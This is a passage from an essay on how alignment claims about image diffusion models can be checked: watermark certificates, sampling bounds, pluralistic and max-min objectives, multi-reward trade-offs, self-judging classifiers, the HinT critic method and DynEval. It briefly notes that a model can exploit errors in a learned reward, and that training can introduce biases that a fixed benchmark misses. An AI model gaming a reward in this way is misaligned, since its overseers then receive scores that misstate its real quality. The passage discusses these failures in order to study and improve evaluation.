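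The certificate also requires access to the weights. Qi and colleagues say that the method becomes an ordinary watermark, without a guarantee, if the authority can only send prompts to the suspected model. Even the full certificate covers only whether one private classifier will keep recognising one planted signal, so the model could pass the check and still draw the wrong number of apples or produce harmful images.

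### Why "harmless" resists a formula

The watermark can be proved because its owner defined it exactly. A maze planner can be verified for a similar reason, since "stay clear of the walls" is a statement about coordinates. Proving that an image generator is harmless would require a rule that correctly classifies every possible image as harmful or harmless.

Part of the difficulty is that harm often depends on facts outside the image. A realistic picture of a woman in a bikini may be an advertisement she posed for or a fake made without her consent. A picture of a riot may be an illustration or false evidence of an event that never happened. The harmless and harmful versions could have identical pixels, so no function of the pixels alone can separate them.

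"Faithful" is easier to define for some prompts than for others, but even "three apples" requires deciding whether to count apples in a mirror or half hidden behind a bowl. The usual solution is to use a second network to assess the image. In the contest's image-generator task, the prompt is a distance to a vehicle, and the property to prove is that a second network's estimate of the distance in the image is close to the requested one. If that network's estimates are wrong for some images, the proof can be correct even though the vehicle is at the wrong distance.

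Better specification languages don't remove this problem. VNN-LIB 2.0, which the contest introduced this year, can describe properties that involve several networks, but someone still has to supply a network that recognises harm correctly.

### Can outsiders verify that training influence is gone?

An artist may want proof that a model no longer depends on pictures the developer used without permission. Testing the model's outputs can sometimes show that the pictures still influence it, for example if it reproduces one almost exactly. But such tests can't prove that the influence is gone, because models with different training histories can produce the same outputs.

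If 1,000 independent prompts produce no imitation of the artist's style, the 95% upper confidence limit on the imitation rate is 0.3% for prompts of that kind. As with concept erasure, this result can't show whether the style was removed or only suppressed. Nor would imitation show that the model learned from the artist's own work, since it could have learned the style from other people's copies.

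Cert-LAS shows that detection is difficult even when the owner planted the watermark and holds the classifier that reveals it. When Qi and colleagues checked with five other classifiers, the watermark response never reached the threshold. An outsider looking for the trace of an ordinary training picture has no such classifier, so a negative result is weak evidence that the trace was removed. Stronger evidence would have to include the developer's records of the training data and the training run.

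### What partial guarantees are good for

Partial guarantees can still be useful. A 0.3% limit on the failure rate may be enough for a buyer if a failure means getting the number of apples wrong, and the buyer can check the assumptions more easily when the use is narrow.

Some uses are so narrow that people can check every image. A shop that wants pictures of 40 products in seven colours needs only 280 prompts. The shop could generate 20 images for each prompt, have people inspect all 5,600, and use only those that pass. It would lose most of the model's flexibility, but it wouldn't need any assumption about future prompts.

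An open-ended service can't do this, but it can monitor a random sample of its real output. If people check 1,000 images a day from different users and find no failures in 30 days, the 95% upper limit on that month's failure rate is about one in 10,000. The sample comes from actual requests, so the tester doesn't have to guess the mix of prompts. The limit applies only to the past month, and any failures will already have reached users. Even so, if a new fault raised the failure rate to 1%, the next day's sample would contain about ten failures, and the operator could switch the feature off.

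## Proposals for alignment that can be checked

Liu and colleagues end their survey of diffusion alignment with three research directions: modelling preferences that differ between people, learning from less human data, and using a diffusion model to evaluate its own images. They proposed these to make alignment better or cheaper, not easier to verify. Modelling different preferences would make claims about alignment more precise, but replacing human judgments with a model's could remove some of the evidence needed to check those claims.

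### Whose preferences count?

Pluralistic alignment tries to represent a range of human preferences instead of a single average. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish three possible goals. For an image model given the prompt "a wedding", each goal would need a different test:

- Overton pluralism means covering the range of views that people hold. A test would generate many weddings and count the traditions that appear.
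- Steerable pluralism means following a chosen perspective. A test would name a tradition and check whether the images fit it.
- Distributional pluralism means matching the answers of a chosen population. A test would compare the mix of traditions in the images with what a sample of people in India, say, picture when they read the prompt.

A model that drew one Hindu wedding in 20 might pass an Overton test and fail a distributional test for India.

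People also disagree about harm. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, had a large and demographically varied pool of people rate images for 1,000 prompts. Demographic groups differed in what they considered harmful, in ways that depended on the context. A majority vote hides such disagreement. If 30% of people find an image harmful, the majority of a random panel of three will flag it only about 22% of the time.

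### The max-min objective

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) studied language models tuned on a single reward learned from groups that want different things. The reward fits the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. They proved a lower bound on how far the tuned model falls short of the best model for a group. The bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share shrinks. In their experiment, a majority favoured positive film reviews and a minority favoured concise ones. The tuned model wrote very positive text and ignored conciseness.

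Their alternative learns a separate reward r_u for each group u, then improves the result for whichever group is worst off:

maximise the smallest value, over all groups u, of E[ r_u(c, x) ] − β · KL( p_θ ‖ p_ref )

If the data don't show which group each person belongs to, an algorithm can infer it. The algorithm alternates between assigning each person to the reward that best predicts their choices and refitting each reward to the people assigned to it.

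Suppose 80% of a service's users like glossy images and 20% like plain ones. The table shows invented figures for the percentage of images each group finds acceptable.

| | Majority | Minority | Average over users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Tuned for the average | 80 | 30 | 70 |
| Tuned for the worst-off group | 68 | 66 | 67.6 |

Tuning for the average raises the overall score by ten points but halves the minority's acceptance rate. A benchmark that reported only the average would rank this model first. It would reveal the minority's loss only if it reported each group's results before and after tuning, and the number of judgments each result is based on.

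Those numbers matter because small groups give noisy results. If 1,000 people each judge one image, only about 200 belong to the minority, so its acceptance rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Reporting only the lowest group score also biases the result downward. With ten equally satisfied groups of 200, the lowest measured score would average about five points below the true rate.

The max-min objective also has a weakness as a goal, since a small group that dislikes nearly every image can determine the outcome for everyone. Changing how people are grouped can change which model is best. For verification, groups that developers name in advance are more useful than groups an algorithm infers, because a tester can recruit new members of a named group and repeat the measurement.

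### Trade-offs between rewards

Conflicts also arise between qualities that the same person wants. *ParetoSlider* (2026) points out that training on one combined reward commits a model to one trade-off, and instead aims for a single model that can cover a range of them. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) combines models that developers have tuned separately. If p₁ and p₂ are the optimal models for two rewards, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to one, the optimum for the weighted reward is proportional to

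p₁(x|c)^w₁ · p₂(x|c)^w₂

This follows from the exponential formula for the optimum, because multiplying exponentials adds the rewards. The method applies the same idea at each denoising step and needs no retraining. The result is exact only if both models are optimal for their own rewards, which real training doesn't guarantee.

An adjustable trade-off between rewards gives users more control, but it also creates more work for testers because every setting is in effect a different model. Testing 11 slider positions takes 11 times as many images as testing one to the same precision. If one of the rewards is for safety, the developer also has to set a minimum weight for it, or a user could turn it down to zero.

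*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewards can conflict. Training a model on CLIP alone for 400 steps raised its CLIP score by 7.3% but lowered its HPS score by 2.8%. The paper proposes reporting the share of images that beat the baseline's on every reward and the share that do worse on every reward. With the paper's own method, 48.0% of images beat the baseline's on both of two rewards, but only 17.1% did so on all four. If the two models were equally good, the figure for four rewards would be 6.3% if the rewards were unrelated, and higher if they tended to agree. An average score could rise without showing that most images had failed to improve on at least one reward.

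These shares could also describe groups of people if each group had its own score. But neither share would count an image that the majority likes more and the minority likes less, so a benchmark would still need each group's separate results.

*The urban right to AI* (2026) describes a version of Stable Diffusion XL tuned on criteria that a community defined. People comparing its images with the original model's could choose neither, and the evaluation includes these neutral answers in its results, which keeps another kind of information that averages discard. The training method could not use neutral answers as directly because it needs one preferred image per pair, so the project had to reduce judgments on several criteria to a single label.

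### Training data without human judges

In AI feedback, a model replaces human annotators, as GPT-4 Vision did for VP-Score. According to Liu and colleagues, it produced 1.2 million annotations on prompt-following, fidelity, aesthetics and harmlessness, and gave reasons for them. The reasons help with verification because a person can check whether a stated fault is in the image. But such feedback can carry over the annotating model's biases, and repeated training on synthetic data can degrade a model.

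Liu and colleagues also suggest making image pairs from algorithms of known quality. If algorithm A usually follows prompts better than algorithm B, a developer can label A's image as the preferred one without asking anybody. An automatic metric then removes the pairs in which A's image doesn't score clearly higher.

The filter improves the labels, but the same metric cannot detect the mistakes that remain. Suppose people would prefer A's image in 70% of pairs, and the metric matches their preference 80% of the time, whichever image they prefer. Keeping only the pairs where the metric scores A's image higher cuts the share of wrong labels from 30% to about 10%. In all the remaining errors, the metric also scores the wrong image higher, so an evaluation with the same metric would find no errors. The test therefore needs a judge that was not involved in making or filtering the labels.

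Training pairs are easier to verify when one sample is deliberately given a known fault. In audio generation, Tango 2 trains on pairs in which the worse sample lacks a requested sound or has the sounds in the wrong order. A listener can confirm the fault without judging which sample is better overall. An image developer could similarly ask for four apples and use a picture of three as the worse example.

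### How a diffusion model can judge images

Self-alignment rests on the hypothesis that a large diffusion model already knows much about what people want but has no way to express it. One way to extract that knowledge is a diffusion classifier, the technique that Cert-LAS uses to read its watermark. It chooses the description that lets the model predict the noise added to an image with the smallest average error:

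error(c) = average over t and ε of wₜ · ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, c, t)‖²

The weight wₜ sets how much each noise level counts, and the classifier uses the same noise samples for every description. Suppose a model generates an image for "four monkeys", and the average error is 0.120 with that prompt and 0.118 with "three monkeys". The classifier chooses "three monkeys" because its error is lower, so the model has in effect been used to detect its own mistake.

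*Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. The study generated images from GenEval prompts with three versions of Stable Diffusion, then had each version match images to the correct prompt over wrong ones, such as "left of" over "right of", "above" and "below". The models did well on their own images and much worse on each other's. The drop was largest for Stable Diffusion 3-medium, the best generator of the three. On existing benchmarks, diffusion classifiers did worse than CLIP at counting.

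This supports self-judgement less than it seems to, because the main analysis used only images that three people had all approved as correct. It shows that a model can recognise its successes but doesn't test whether it can recognise its failures, which a self-judge must also do. For position prompts, only six of Stable Diffusion 1.5's 400 images passed the human check, so the result for that category is weak evidence about a typical image.

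### Hindsight Twins

*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) describes a less extreme approach called Hindsight Twins, or HinT. The image model learns from its own output, but an outside critic, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B, finds the errors. If the prompt is "four brown monkeys" and the image shows three, the critic identifies the error and writes a fuller prompt for the image model to learn from.

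The critic tends to add things nobody requested, such as a mossy log or sunset light. Between 59% and 74% of its revisions added a setting or lighting. Training on the whole revision teaches the model these additions along with the correct number.

HinT therefore has the critic leave a gap in the revised prompt where the error was, and fills it twice. One version, r, says "four" and its twin, r′, says "three". The rest of the wording is identical. The training target for the model's velocity is

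v* = v(c) + 2λσ · [ v(r) − v(r′) ]

where c is the user's prompt, σ is the noise level from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The log and the sunset appear in both twins, so most of their effect cancels, and the difference between four and three remains.

The table compares the GenEval 2 geometric means of HinT and two alternatives on Qwen-Image-2512. One alternative learns from the whole revision, and the other contrasts the revision with the user's prompt edited to describe the error.

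| | Official judge | Second judge | Official judge, sunset critic | Sunset images, sunset critic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.8 | 48.8 | 31.8 | 1.4 |
| Whole revision | 33.9 | 51.3 | 31.2 | 87.1 |
| Revision against edited prompt | 44.4 | 58.7 | 37.6 | 98.6 |
| HinT | 49.0 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 1.2 |

The first two columns of figures come from models trained on 800 prompts that were not in the benchmark. The official judge belongs to the same Qwen family as the critic, so Li and colleagues added InternVL3.5-38B, from another developer, as a judge. The gain was 14.0 points with InternVL and 17.2 with the official judge, and the four models ranked in the same order with both. This is good evidence that HinT didn't just learn the Qwen models' mistakes. However, the two judges' scores for the base model differ by 17 points, so scores from different judges can't be compared directly.

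The last two columns come from a stress test that used the benchmark's own prompts for training. Li and colleagues instructed the critic to describe every scene in warm sunset light, then used InternVL to check whether each of the tuned model's images was lit that way. HinT kept the share of sunset-lit images at the base model's level, while both alternatives produced sunset light in most images. A second vision-language model gave nearly identical results for the lighting.

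HinT still made plain backgrounds more common, which nobody had asked it to do. With the ordinary critic, the share of Stable Diffusion 3.5-Medium's images with plain backgrounds rose from 62.2% to 76.2% after six rounds of training and to 82.9% after nine. Li and colleagues treat this as preserving clean backgrounds, but a user who likes scenery might consider it a new bias.

### Does a second judge restore independence?

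The main objection to self-judgement is that a model can't correct or report a flaw it doesn't recognise. The InternVL results partly support the reply that a held-out judge restores the independent check. But InternVL answered the same GenEval 2 questions as the official judge, so it could catch images that the official judge had misread, but not faults that the questions left out.

In the sunset test, contrasting the revision with the edited prompt raised the official score from 31.8 to 37.6, while 98.6% of the images became sunsets. The benchmark couldn't detect the change because none of its questions concerned lighting. The researchers found it by asking about sunsets, which they knew to do because they had introduced the change themselves.

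Training can also create habits that nobody planted. Li and colleagues ran a variant that left the critic's rewriting in the training target at full strength. In one of two runs with the ordinary critic, 25.9% of images had sunset skies by the end, although only 4.5% of the revisions had mentioned warm light. In the other run, the images developed detailed scenery instead. A fixed list of questions might miss either habit, so a tester should also show people images from before and after training and ask what has changed.

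Random errors in the criticism did much less harm. When Li and colleagues replaced half of the valid critiques with ones written for other failed prompts, HinT's score on Stable Diffusion 3.5-Medium fell only from 30.9 to 28.4. This test didn't cover a critic that always makes the same mistake, such as counting seven objects as six, which would be more dangerous because its errors wouldn't cancel out.

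### DynEval: new questions for every image

Liu and colleagues also criticise existing benchmarks as static and unable to follow changes in what people prefer. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, July 2026) replaces the fixed list of questions with ones written by a small vision-language model. The first questions cover whether the image matches the prompt and whether it contains likely distortions. The model then lists the objects in the image and writes questions about each one's shape, texture and completeness. It answers every question with a score from 1 to 5, and the total gives equal weight to alignment and image quality.

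DynEval was trained on 250,000 examples labelled by a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, with no human ratings. On seven datasets that do have human ratings, the larger of its two versions had rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.80 with those ratings. It led the other automatic judges on five of the datasets, and GenEval 2's method led on the other two. Marjit and colleagues also report leads on four more datasets, but say these lack human annotations, so those results are not clear evidence of agreement with people.

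Even with a good correlation, the total score doesn't make a claim about alignment verifiable, because it averages alignment with quality. An image with 2 for alignment and 5 for quality gets 3.5, the same as one with 5 for alignment and 2 for quality. Reporting the two scores separately would at least show whether a model is weak at following the prompt or at producing good images.

Writing new questions also makes results harder to compare. DynEval wrote an average of 14 quality questions for images with up to five objects and 67 for images with 16 to 20. Two models can therefore be scored on different questions for the same prompt, and a model that draws simpler scenes may get easier ones. The judge stays fixed, so it could still drift as GenEval's detector did. Retraining it could reduce the drift, but the scores from before and after would come from different tests.

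Evaluators could keep results comparable by saving the images from earlier models and rescoring them whenever the judge changes. They would also need a fixed set of human-rated images to check whether the new judge is more accurate or only stricter. Even then, DynEval would be a poor second judge for HinT, because HinT's critic, GenEval 2's official judge and the model used to train DynEval are all versions of Qwen3-VL and may share some errors.

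### Molecules can be measured

Some uses of diffusion models can be tested more objectively than image generation, where no instrument can measure whether a picture is beautiful or harmless. According to Liu and colleagues, AliDiff uses preference optimisation to tune a diffusion model towards molecules with desired properties such as binding affinity, which is how strongly a molecule attaches to a target protein. The reward is a prediction, and Liu and colleagues warn that it may not match real chemistry. A model could learn to exploit the prediction's errors, as image models do.

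A chemist can in principle make a molecule that the diffusion model generated and measure how strongly it binds to the target protein. The measurement doesn't depend on the reward model or on anyone's taste, so it can be used to check a claim that the model is aligned. If 12 of 60 randomly chosen molecules bound at the required strength, the 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate on that protein would be about 12% to 32%.

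The molecules would have to be a random sample of the model's output. Testing only those with the best predicted binding would measure the model and the prediction method together, and would favour molecules whose binding had been overestimated. If the chemists couldn't make some of the 60, leaving those out could also distort the rate. To be a useful drug, a molecule that binds must also reach its target in the body and do little harm elsewhere.
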